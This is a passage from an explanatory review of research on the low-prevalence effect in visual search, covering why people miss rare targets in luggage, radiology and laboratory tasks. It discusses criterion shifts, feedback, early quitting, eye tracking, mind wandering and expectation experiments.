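The criterion shift is very large by the standards of psychology. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person at low prevalence has a stricter criterion than about 96% of people at medium prevalence. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average shift, while the prediction interval gives the range in which a new experiment's result should fall. That range runs from almost no shift to twice the average, so a new experiment should find a stricter criterion at low prevalence, but the size of the shift could vary widely.

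Feedback was one of two features of the experiments associated with the size of the shift. In 22 of the 62 comparisons, people learned after every image whether they had been right. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in these comparisons than in those without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). If all the comparisons count equally, this implies an average g of about −2.4 with feedback and −1.5 without it. Feedback may strengthen the effect because it keeps confirming that targets are rare.

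The estimate is imprecise, and it compares different experiments, which may have differed in more than their feedback. Cox (2026), who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, tested the role of feedback directly in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* by comparing searches with and without feedback after each answer. People missed more targets at low prevalence only when they got feedback. The pooled experiments suggest a smaller effect without feedback, and Cox's suggest none. Both results support Caruso and colleagues' warning that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn of their mistakes.

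Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials did not reliably change the criterion. But all six comparisons with this kind of feedback came from one publication, so they cannot show whether feedback has to be immediate.

The shift also grew with the gap between the two prevalences, by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point (confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096). The gaps ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the widest should produce a shift about 1.2 standard deviations larger than the narrowest. Caruso and colleagues describe the relationship as roughly linear and conclude that people adjust to how rare targets are instead of switching into a general low-prevalence mode.

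The straight line is a poor guide to real screening, though. A fall in prevalence from 1% to 0.1% widens the gap by 0.9 percentage points, which on this line would add only 0.05 standard deviations to the shift. A logarithmic relationship predicts a substantial change because prevalence has fallen tenfold. Misses in the luggage experiment and the phone game followed the logarithmic pattern, and the best criterion also depends on the logarithm of the odds. The pooled data provide little basis for choosing between the two relationships, since most of the low prevalences were between 2 and 5% and few were below 1%. The phone game is therefore the best of this evidence for the rarest targets, despite its uncontrolled differences between objects.

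#### How far to trust the average

The size of the average shift is less certain than its direction. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller, less precise studies reported larger shifts, and a statistical test indicated that this was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013). Publication bias could cause this pattern, because if small studies with weak results tend to stay unpublished, the published ones will have unusually strong results. The results for d′ showed no such pattern.

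Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experiments are the more likely cause, because the results varied greatly and the small studies may have used tasks that produce larger shifts. They add that a few unpublished null results would not overturn an average so far from zero. That is a convincing argument that the shift exists, but not that its estimated size is right. They also point to the prediction interval, which includes only negative values, but they calculated it from the same published results, so any bias would affect it too.

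Missing data adds to the uncertainty, since fewer than half of the about 140 comparisons that met the criteria for inclusion came with enough data to use. But Caruso and colleagues probably underestimated the shift, measured as g, in some comparisons. When the same people had searched at both prevalences and a paper did not report how closely their two results were correlated, the calculation treated them as separate groups.

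An earlier meta-analysis, Todd Horowitz's *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), also concluded, mainly, that prevalence changes the criterion and not d′. It used 37 comparisons from 13 publications. Seven of those publications are also among the 29 that Caruso and colleagues used, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent analyses would give. The other 22 publications in the Caruso analysis were not in Horowitz's, so the conclusion held when much more evidence was added.

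The two analyses differ on whether the type of image matters. Horowitz found smaller criterion shifts with simulated luggage and larger ones with simple shapes, which would make laboratory tasks with shapes a misleading model of airport screening. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable differences between types of image, though they had too few experiments with shapes to test that category properly. They suggest that Horowitz's result may have come from treating comparisons from the same publication as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is. Their method accounts for this dependence. They also found no reliable effect of time limits or professional experience.

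### What an unchanged d′ means for a missed target

Misses can rise a lot even when d′ stays the same. Suppose people searching images for tumours have a d′ of 2 and start with a neutral criterion, and their criteria have a standard deviation of 0.3. The pooled shift of 1.8 standard deviations then raises c from zero to 0.54. Among 10,000 images, 100 of which show tumours, misses double from 16 to 32, while false alarms fall from about 1,570 to 610. The searchers therefore miss tumours in 16 more people but spare about 960 healthy people a false alarm.

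Because d′ stays constant, the image of a missed tumour may have contained enough evidence for the searcher to report it, had they been willing to accept more false alarms. In that case, lowering the criterion could help more than training people to see better. In this model, the additional misses are all tumours that give moderate evidence, since searchers still report the obvious ones and would have missed the faintest ones at either criterion.

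Some misses at low prevalence would have happened even if targets were common. In the luggage experiment, people missed 30% of the tools at 1% prevalence and 7% when tools were common. If rarity never helped anyone find a tool, it accounts for 23 of every 30 misses at 1% prevalence, or about three-quarters. The hit rates don't show which misses those were.

Measures that combine hits and false alarms in other ways can make a change of criterion look like a loss of ability. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a corrected hit rate, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, of 0.58 at 50% prevalence and 0.40 at 10%. Someone with a constant d′ of 1.6 would produce both figures by raising their criterion from zero to about 0.95. The corrected hit rate is highest when the criterion is neutral and falls as people favour either answer more strongly.

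People's ability to detect targets may decline somewhat at low prevalence, since the confidence interval for the pooled d′ includes an average loss of up to 0.37 standard deviations. Single experiments vary more widely. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015) found a lower d′ at low and medium prevalence than at high prevalence in displays of six items. This difference was very small compared with the change in the criterion, which Miyazaki still regards as the main cause of the effect.

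A stable d′ also does not mean that the searcher looked at the target, because the effects of early quitting and unequal curves on d′ can cancel out.

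## Experiments that trace where a search fails

Someone who misses a gun in an X-ray image may never have looked at it, may have mistaken it for a hairdryer, or may have recognised it just after pressing the key for "absent". Hit and false alarm rates cannot distinguish these errors, so psychologists have let people take back their last answer, tracked their eyes, used displays that people cannot leave early, and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about.

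### Answers that come too soon

When targets are rare, people press the "absent" key dozens of times in a row, and they may press it again out of habit even though they have seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this by letting people undo their answers. Twenty young adults looked for a tool in displays of 3 to 18 objects, shown as blurred grey photographs on a white background. Each person searched 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, without feedback. Half of them could reverse their last answer by pressing another key while the next display was on the screen.

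| Prevalence | Misses, group that could not correct | Misses, group that could correct: first answers | Misses, same group after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed about two-thirds of the effect. When prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, the second group's miss rate rose by 19 percentage points in first answers but by only six after corrections. Of the corrections, 94% reversed a miss. The display vanished as soon as people answered, so they cannot have found the missed tools by looking again.

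The timing of the answers also suggests that people noticed some of their mistakes. In the group that could not correct them, people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. They slowed down again just after a miss, although nobody had told them about it.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity causes errors of action rather than perception, and that it does not affect misses when people can correct themselves, but their data support a weaker claim. After corrections, people still missed 10% of the rarest tools and 4% of the most common ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but only ten people could correct their answers, and each saw just 20 tools at 2% prevalence, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. A correction also doesn't prove that the person had recognised the tool before answering.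 Instead of pressing the wrong key, they may have quit slightly too early, while still working out what the last object was, and recognised it a moment later from memory.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They also let people correct their answers, but used realistic images of luggage, and the low-prevalence effect persisted. Objects in the bags overlapped, unlike those in Fleck and Mitroff's displays, so people were probably less likely to realise that they had just seen a target.

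Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, found a similar division when they made people wait before answering. The wait removed the effect when people looked for a line at a different angle from the others, but not when they looked for a T among Ls. The odd line stands out almost at once, so people who miss it have probably answered too fast. To find the T, people have to search through the items, and they can stop before they reach it.

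Wolfe and colleagues tried to slow people down with "speeding tickets", penalties for answering too quickly, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff object that people may have avoided the penalty by starting each search later, or been distracted from searching by having to judge the time.

Hasty answers should matter most in fast work. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per display on average, and airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff think hasty answers cause few of the misses in radiology.

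### Targets that people overlook or reject

An eye tracker records where a person looks, so researchers can use it to separate search errors, in which the person never looks at the target, from identification errors, in which they look at it but still answer "absent". The two-threshold model predicts that both become more common when targets are rare.

In Peltier and Becker's (2016) search task with still displays, 76% of misses at 10% prevalence were search errors and 24% were identification errors, according to Becker and colleagues. People also inspected fewer items before answering "absent" when targets were rare.

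The time people spent on each item suggests that their judgement also changed. At low prevalence they looked more briefly at harmless items and longer at targets. They would do this if they began each inspection leaning towards "harmless", because they would then need little evidence to confirm that view and a lot to overturn it. Becker and colleagues mention another possibility, that people set a time limit for judging each item and shorten it when targets are rare. A shorter limit would explain the brief looks at harmless items, but less easily the longer looks at targets.

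The proportions of search and identification errors at low prevalence do not show how much each kind adds to the rise in misses. Suppose people miss 20 of 100 common targets, including ten they never look at, and 40 of 100 rare targets, including 30 they never look at. Search errors then make up 75% of the misses of rare targets but account for the entire rise. People make ten identification errors in both cases, but they are slightly stricter about what they accept as a target when targets are rare. They reject 14% of the 70 rare targets they look at, compared with 11% of the 90 common ones.

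Identification errors matter more when people have no extra reason to stop searching. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) tracked people's eyes as they searched for a common and a rare T, the task described earlier. Half of the displays contained a target, so people had good reason to keep looking. They missed the rarer T mainly because they looked at it without recognising it.

*Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (Hout, Walenchok and colleagues, 2015) used pictures of objects instead of letters. People looked for teddy bears and butterflies at the same time, one of which was rare, and again half of the displays contained a target. People failed to report 12 to 34% of the rare targets they looked at directly. They also took longer to first look at rare targets, which suggests that rarity weakens guidance. Eye tracking in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*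 also suggests that mixing in known targets helps by improving guidance.

Search errors can therefore occur because some people stop early and others keep searching but attend to items that resemble the more common target. An eye tracker records both errors as a failure to look at the target.

Godwin and colleagues' findings are compatible with Peltier and Becker's because the two tasks gave people different reasons to stop. Someone who quits early misses few targets if only one display in ten contains any, but many if half of them do. A radiologist who screens healthy women is in the first situation. An airport screener who often finds water bottles but hardly ever a gun is closer to the second, and may search the whole bag but still mistake the gun for something else.

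Eye movements are an imperfect guide to what people noticed. People can dismiss an item they see from the corner of the eye, and their gaze can rest on an item while they think about something else. The share of misses that occur in places people never looked at also differs between tasks. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which radiologists had not looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. The remaining misses, up to two-thirds, were in places where they had looked.

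### Searches that people cannot cut short

If early quitting caused most of the effect, the effect should shrink when people cannot quit. Hout and colleagues tested this by showing pictures in rapid succession and asking for an answer only at the end. People still missed a larger share of the rare targets. Colquhoun and Baddeley found similar results in the 1960s when they asked people to press a key whenever one circle in a group was slightly larger than the rest. The groups changed at a fixed pace and there was no key for "absent", but people missed more of the large circles when these were rare. People could still have stopped examining a group before it changed, so a fixed pace does not prevent all early quitting.

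Becker and colleagues' experiments with moving letters provide weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. In the first experiment, with 193 people, the hit rate was about four percentage points lower at 10% prevalence than at 40% in still displays, and about six points lower in moving ones. They found no reliable difference between these two effects, but their standard errors imply a margin of about eight points either way on that difference, which is larger than either effect. The effect in moving displays could therefore be much smaller or much larger than in still ones. In the second experiment, people looked for a rare and a more common letter at once, and hit rates for the two letters differed by four to five points in both kinds of display. This makes it less likely that the effect in moving displays was due to chance.

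People also seem to have searched the two kinds of display differently. They found targets across a wide area in still displays, but mostly in the upper middle of the screen in moving ones. Becker and colleagues infer that people watching the moving displays kept their eyes in one place and judged letters as they drifted past. The researchers did not track eye movements, and they acknowledge that participants at home may have looked away or stopped searching for part of the 24 minutes, which could not be detected from their answers.

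Other experiments with continuous displays have had conflicting results. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reported that people missed rarer targets more often, but in one of its experiments this held only for targets that differed in orientation, because people found nearly all of the colour targets. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Muhl-Richardson and colleagues in which prevalence had no detectable effect on accuracy. The items in that experiment changed colour gradually and were targets only a small part of the time, even in the condition with more targets, which may have hidden an effect.

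People also miss targets more often when targets are rare in searches that are almost complete. In *No stone unturned*, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) asked people to turn virtual cubes with a cursor and look for a T among Ls. Each face of a cube had one letter on it. In one experiment, 53 people searched four cubes at a time, and in another, 50 people searched eight. Some searched at 10% prevalence and others at 50%.

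In both experiments, the odds that people would find the T were less than half as high at 10% prevalence as at 50%. Yet people took just as long to answer "absent" at 10% and turned the cubes just as fast. The answer times were at least nine times more probable if prevalence did not affect them than if it did. At either prevalence, people brought about 95% of the hidden faces into view before answering "absent". Doubling the number of cubes did not make them search less thoroughly, even though a complete search then took about 40 seconds instead of 20.

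This is strong evidence that the effect can occur without early quitting. Dewis and colleagues suggest that people applied a stricter criterion to each letter when targets were rare. They also suggest that people may have searched so thoroughly because it is hard to remember which faces of a turning cube one has already checked. People might be less careful in a messier search, such as one through a full suitcase.

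The experiments do not establish that the additional misses were identification errors. Most of the missed targets had been in view, but this was true at both prevalences (92% at 10% prevalence and 96% at 50%). People often miss things while they are handling objects, perhaps because the handling takes up some of their attention. Without an eye tracker, it is also impossible to know whether they looked at a cube face that was in view, since it may have turned towards them while they were watching another cube. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because each person in the low-prevalence groups searched for only about 12 targets.

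### Mind wandering

Long runs of images without a target are dull, and bored people's minds wander. In a separate study, Dewis and colleagues examined how much of the low-prevalence effect mind wandering might explain. They analysed data from 60 people, who each searched 1,420 displays online for a T of a particular colour among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. Participants were not told whether their search responses were correct, because learning of a miss might have led them to say that their mind had wandered.

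People missed more targets when they reported mind wandering, and the increase was larger at low prevalence. Dewis and colleagues then used Bayes factors to compare statistical models of whether people found the target. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. The data were 8 to 10 times more probable under this model than under the models that included both, and more than 1,000 times more probable than under the models without mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect, but they think rarity probably also has some direct effect.

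The comparison between models is less decisive than these figures suggest. A second test, which estimated how well each model would predict new data, did not clearly separate the best model from those that included prevalence. When Dewis and colleagues estimated both influences in one model, prevalence still had a clear effect of its own.

The design also makes it easy to leave prevalence out of the models. Each person searched at only one prevalence, and each model gives every person their own baseline hit rate, so the baselines can absorb much of the difference between the two groups. They cannot absorb the effect of mind wandering in the same way, because mind wandering varies within each person's session. The best model also includes no effect of prevalence on mind wandering, so it links mind wandering to misses but does not explain why misses increase when targets become rare.

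At low prevalence, people clearly reported more mind-wandering only after displays with a target. This is odd because nobody knows which kind of display is coming next, so if rarity makes people's minds wander, it should do so equally for both kinds. Perhaps finding a target makes people say that they were concentrating, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the increase was about as large when Dewis and colleagues looked only at targets that people had found.

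Mind wandering also cannot explain all the effects of rare targets, because some of its effects are the opposite. People whose minds had wandered were slightly slower to answer "absent" and made more false alarms, whereas people searching for rare targets usually answer "absent" faster and make fewer false alarms. Mind wandering therefore seems to reduce discriminability (d′). In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, rare targets led to a much stricter criterion but no consistent change in d′.

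Dewis and colleagues may still have underestimated how often people's minds wander in ordinary searches, because the frequent questions about it could have brought participants' attention back to the task. The targets were also simple letters, which people often found even while thinking about something else. Mind wandering might cause more misses when the target is a partly hidden weapon in a suitcase.

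### Which explanations suit which tasks

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they concern different moments in a search. A searcher may fail to attend to a rare target, stop searching before reaching it, look at it and judge it harmless, or recognise it too late to press the right key. Mind-wandering could make several of these failures more likely. How much each failure contributes to missed targets depends on the task.

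| Explanation | Tasks in which it has the most support | Findings it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty answers | Fast searches for targets that are easy to recognise | Misses in luggage images even when people can correct themselves |
| Early quitting | Searches of still images in which all targets are rare | More misses of the rarer of two targets, and more misses among cubes that people had searched almost completely |
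| Stricter judgement of each item | Searches for a rare and a common target together, and possibly searches by hand | Faster "absent" answers, and targets that people never looked at |
| Weaker guidance | Searches for a rare and a common target together | Targets that people looked at and rejected |
| Mind wandering | Long, monotonous searches | Faster "absent" answers and fewer false alarms |

Early quitting and a raised activation threshold are harder to tell apart. The activation threshold, described by Becker and colleagues, is how closely an item must resemble the target before people inspect it. Both explanations predict that people will inspect fewer items in a still image and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare, so the high share of search errors that Peltier and Becker found supports them equally. The cube experiments do not distinguish between them either, because a person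 can bring a letter into view without attending to it.

Eye tracking during a search of moving displays could help show whether people quit too early or have a higher activation threshold. People who quit should look away from the screen or stop following the letters, while people with a higher threshold should keep watching but look at fewer of the letters that pass. The difference matters in practice because forcing people to spend longer on each image should help those who quit too early, but may do little for those who keep searching and never pick out the target.

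## Experiments on what searchers expect and are told

Searchers can adjust to rare targets only if they have some idea of how rare the targets are. They may get this from the cases they have already examined or from what someone tells them, and either source can be wrong. In most prevalence experiments, the true prevalence changes together with the prevalence searchers experience and, if the experimenter announces it, the prevalence they are told. Any of the three could then cause a rise in misses.

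What searchers expect, what they are told and what they experience often differ at work. A radiologist who moves from an emergency department to routine screening may keep expecting many abnormal images for a while, whatever the new employer says. What people experience also depends on what they notice. Someone who misses 40% of targets at 10% prevalence and raises no false alarms finds a target in only 6% of cases. Unless someone points out the misses, targets will seem even rarer than they are.

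### Telling radiologists different things about the same images

Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, changed what radiologists expected while keeping the true prevalence fixed. They asked 22 experienced radiologists to look for nodules, small round growths that can be cancer, in 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal. Each radiologist read the set twice. Before one reading, the researchers told the first group that 9 images were abnormal, and before the other they said 15. The second group heard 15 and 22, and the third heard 15 before one reading and no number before the other.

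What participants were told about the number of abnormal images had no reliable effect on their accuracy, which Reed and colleagues measured by the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off, and the area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade-press account of the study, the first group scored 0.91 when it expected 9 abnormal images and 0.93 when it expected 15. The second scored 0.87 when it expected 15 and 0.85 when it expected 22. The third scored 0.92 with a number and 0.91 without one.

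The area under the ROC curve would have stayed the same even if the radiologists had moved their criterion, because it covers every possible criterion. The error rates are more informative. Reed and colleagues predicted more misses when radiologists expected few abnormal images and more false alarms when they expected many, but found no support for this. However, the numbers the radiologists were given implied prevalences of 30 to 73%, so even a radiologist who believed them had no reason to change criterion drastically. An area of 0.91 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion for that d′ gives a miss rate of 17% at 50% prevalence and 31% at 30%. With about seven radiologists in each group, the study could easily have missed a shift half that size. The radiologists may also not have believed the numbers, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge.

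Expectations did change how long the radiologists searched. In *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which uses data from this study and a similar later one, radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected the lowest prevalence, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the highest. In terms of the two-threshold model, expectations moved the quitting threshold but had little visible effect on the criterion. The extra time may have revealed few more nodules because the radiologists had already looked at many of those they missed. The later study, *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior*, found that expectations also affected radiologists' confidence, mainly about normal images.

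A patient's history can suggest to radiologists how many images will be abnormal, even though nobody in a clinic tells them. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* tested this with 33 radiologists and 47 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a nodule. Ten of the radiologists read the same X-rays once after being told they came from people with previous cancer and once after being told they came from visa applicants. Their median false alarm rate was 46% with the cancer history and 30% with the visa history, while their median hit rates were similar, at 70% and 65%. The difference in false alarms was the only clear one in nine tests, and readings with no history did not differ reliably from either of the others, so it could be due to chance.

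Littlefair, Brennan and Reed, in *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, also found longer searches when radiologists expected abnormalities. The two eye-tracking studies had conflicting results on how long radiologists looked at nodules they correctly reported. When radiologists expected few nodules, these looks were shorter in Littlefair and colleagues' study but longer in the 2011 study.

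One experiment did find more misses when radiologists expected a low prevalence, but, puzzlingly, they missed the fewest when they expected 50% rather than 80%. Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, showed 13 trainee radiologists ten videos that travel through a patient's colon, reconstructed from CT scans, five of which contained a polyp. The trainees watched the same ten videos three times without feedback, believing that each set came from a different population, with a prevalence of 20%, 50% or 80%. They found 71% of the polyps when they expected 20% prevalence, 86% at 50% and 75% at 80%.

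The difference between 20% and 50% was statistically reliable and in the direction of the low-prevalence effect, but expecting 80% lowered the hit rate when it should have raised it further. Nearly all the trainees found the polyp in three of the videos whatever they expected, so the differences came mostly from the other two. The videos ran at a fixed speed, so the trainees could not save time by stopping early.

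Reed and colleagues suggested that if expectations hardly affect accuracy, researchers can include as many abnormal images in their test sets as is convenient. The experiment doesn't support going that far, because half of the images were abnormal in every reading. How often radiologists actually see abnormal images may affect their accuracy more than the prevalence they are told.

### Announcing the chance of a target

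Psychologists have compared the effects of experience and announcements more directly by giving people a cue before each search. In 2010, Lau and Huang used one background colour to signal a 50% chance of a target and another to signal a 10% chance. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, the colours affected how long people searched before answering "absent", but not their miss rates, which depended on the overall prevalence even in the experiments where the colours were always accurate.

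Ishibashi and colleagues then tested accurate cues at overall prevalences of 20%, 50% and 80%. The cues had a modest effect on how long people took to answer "absent", but it was too small to explain the full effect of prevalence. The researchers concluded that people build up an estimate of prevalence slowly over many trials, and that explicit information can adjust this estimate but not replace it.

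Ishibashi and Kita (2014), in *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches*, found that cues changed the miss rate and the criterion as well as the time to answer "absent". They concluded that a cue can move both thresholds and produce a low-prevalence effect. This conflicts with Lau and Huang's result on misses, though both experiments found that cues affect search time.

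Evidence from touch supports the idea that people can change their criterion from one trial to the next. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, people tried to detect very faint touches after learning how likely a touch was. They were more willing to report a touch when they expected one, shifting their criterion by an average of 0.21. The shift was the same size whether they learned the probability before every trial or once every 12 trials.

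People may show a larger low-prevalence effect when they are told the true prevalence than when they have to discover it. Zhang and Houpt (2020), in *Exaggerated prevalence effect with the explicit prevalence information*, asked people to find a symmetrical T among 25 T-like shapes, in blocks of 80 displays at 10%, 35%, 65% or 90% prevalence. In some sessions participants were told the prevalence of each block, and in others they were told only that some blocks had more targets than others. After each answer, they learned whether it was right.

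At 10% prevalence, the 17 people in the analysis had a stricter criterion for answering "present" when they knew the prevalence from the start. This difference seems to come mostly from the time it takes to learn the prevalence. The difference was no longer clear when Zhang and Houpt compared the first half of the announced blocks with the second half of the unannounced ones. Forty displays of experience therefore had about the same effect as the announcement, in line with Wolfe and Van Wert's estimate of about four dozen trials. At 90%, announcing the prevalence still made people readier to answer "present".

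### Old experience against new instructions

An announcement influences people less when it contradicts what they have already learned. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students play firefighters in smoke-filled virtual buildings. The students walked from room to room, removed explosive cylinders and then rescued a trapped person. Each building held 25 cylinders, and the explosive ones differed from the harmless ones only in width.

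Half of the students trained in buildings with an average of two explosive cylinders and half in buildings with an average of six. The researchers then told them, truthfully, that the test trials would have "far fewer" cylinders to remove, "a lot more" or a similar number. In the six test trials, half of each group faced an average of two explosive cylinders and half faced an average of six.

Students who had trained with six explosive cylinders and now faced two removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two. Tai and colleagues concluded that the students' experience had overridden the instruction that there would be "far fewer", and that their criterion had not yet adjusted. The students who trained with six had seen about three times as many explosive cylinders, so a lack of practice is unlikely to explain their mistakes. However, the instruction gave no number, so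 a student could have believed it and still expected three or four.

Training made no difference for the students who faced six explosive cylinders in the test. An alarm, slower movement and the threat of an explosion did not change the results either, although students rated the pressure higher with these stressors (4.9 out of 10) than without them (2.9). The experiment had only 12 students in each combination of training and test, so it could have missed smaller effects.

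The experiment provides little evidence about misses, which were uncommon in every group. A missed cylinder could mean a failed rescue, whereas removing a harmless one took a few seconds, so students had good reason to remove anything doubtful. Every building also contained at least one explosive cylinder, so the students never went through the long series of searches with nothing to find that produces the low-prevalence effect in most experiments.

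Experience can also carry over between two searches that people do at the same time. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016), one search had a target prevalence of 10%, 50% or 90%, while the other always had 50%. The prevalence of the first search affected performance in the second when both used identical items, but not when the items differed.

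### When a category widens as its members become rare

In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported an effect opposite to the low-prevalence effect and called it prevalence-induced concept change. In their colour task, as described by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, people saw one dot at a time, coloured between purple and blue, and judged whether it was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the in-between dots blue. Levari and colleagues found similar changes when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical.

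Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference came from feedback, because Levari's participants had never learned whether their answers were right. Those participants had also judged single items instead of searching, but that does not explain the difference, because vigilance experiments in the 1960s had already found that people judging one item at a time missed rare signals more often.

To test this, they showed single dots to 60 people online and analysed the results of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots were from the blue half of the range, and then, without warning, only 10% were. After the change, people called fewer dots blue with feedback but more dots blue without it. Their d′ stayed about the same in both conditions, so it was the criterion that had moved, and feedback had reversed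 its direction.

The shift without feedback may be the weaker of the two. In a pilot version, the criterion became stricter by 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and looser by 0.6 without it. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who did the condition without feedback first became more willing to call a shape rounded when rounded shapes were rare, but those who had just finished the condition with feedback kept the strict criterion they had learned there and showed no shift.

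Feedback may matter because it changes which mistakes people know they have made. Suppose someone finds 90% of targets and wrongly reports 10% of non-targets as targets. The table shows what they would learn from 100 answers if these rates stayed the same.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct, there was a target" | 45 | 9 |
| "Correct, there was nothing" | 45 | 81 |
| "Wrong, you missed a target" | 5 | 1 |
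| "Wrong, there was nothing" | 5 | 9 |
| All "yes" answers | 50 | 18 |

With feedback, the person at 10% prevalence is told 81 times that they were right to say no, and so learns that targets are rare. Nine of their ten mistakes are also false alarms, so the obvious remedy is to say yes less often. Without feedback, they can observe only that their "yes" answers have fallen from 50 to 18. They may conclude that they have become too strict and start accepting doubtful items to compensate.

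This explanation works best for categories with no agreed boundary. Without feedback, people can define "blue" as they see fit, so a wider definition is not necessarily a mistake. But whether a skin lesion is cancer does not depend on what the doctor has seen that day, so a doctor who starts calling more harmless lesions cancer is making more errors.

### Feedback in more realistic tasks

Experiments with more realistic images generally confirm that feedback makes people stricter when targets are rare, but they give less support to the idea that people become laxer without it. Caruso and colleagues describe several of these experiments. Wolfe found in 2022 that people classifying skin lesions became stricter with feedback and slightly laxer without it. In a study by Lyu and others, novices and experts looked for cancerous blast cells among healthy white blood cells. Both groups became much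 stricter with feedback and showed no reliable change without it. Papesh and colleagues found the low-prevalence effect in a face-matching task only when people received feedback. Professional fingerprint examiners showed the same pattern in a study that Lyu and colleagues cite.

Song and Wolfe had a similar result with road hazards. The low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback, and people without feedback were comparatively willing to report a hazard, though not enough to count as concept change. In an earlier study, *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people third-of-a-second clips from dashboard cameras and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian on the road or a car braking suddenly. Each experiment in the table had 16 participants, who watched 440 clips at 50% prevalence and 500 at 4%, on different days.

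| Feedback after each clip | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 4% prevalence | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Misses rose by more than 21 percentage points with full feedback and by three points with no feedback. The three-point rise could be chance, but its margin of error is about eight points either way, so a moderate effect without feedback is still possible. People who received no feedback on individual clips still saw their overall accuracy after every 60 trials, though they would have learned little from it about which errors they were making.

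The experiment without feedback also shows that telling people hazards will be rare may have little effect by itself. Kosovicheva and colleagues told everyone before the low-prevalence session that hazards would now be relatively rare, and people still missed about the same proportion as before. In a further experiment with full feedback, people missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. Warning some of them about the low-prevalence effect made no clear difference, but this test was weak because each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence.

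### Single items and full searches

Most of the evidence that the low-prevalence effect depends on feedback comes from tasks with little or no searching. People shown dots, skin lesions or faces only have to judge them, and a road clip ends before anyone could search it thoroughly. In a full search, people can also stop too early, and the evidence is mixed on whether the effect requires feedback.

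In Cox's search experiment, people looked for a T among Ls at prevalences of 80% and 20%, and the results were close to those for single items. When targets were rarer, the 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of them and searched for less time. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they made more false alarms, as expected from concept change.

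But people in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools received no feedback, and their miss rate still roughly tripled when tools became rare, so feedback is not necessary for a large effect. Caruso and colleagues also describe two very similar studies of simulated luggage, one with feedback and one without. The effect was larger with feedback but also occurred without it. Their pooled result, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

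| Kind of task | What people judged or looked for | When targets were rare, with feedback | When targets were rare, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | Dots and shapes (Lyu and colleagues) | Stricter | Laxer, except for shapes judged after a session with feedback |
| Single items | Skin lesions (Wolfe) | Stricter | Slightly laxer |
| Cell identification | Cancerous blood cells (Lyu and others) | Stricter | No reliable change |
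| Brief scenes | Road hazards (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | Many more misses | No reliable change |
| Full search | T among Ls (Cox) | More misses | No reliable change in misses, more false alarms |
| Full search | Tools (Fleck and Mitroff) | Not tested | Many more misses |

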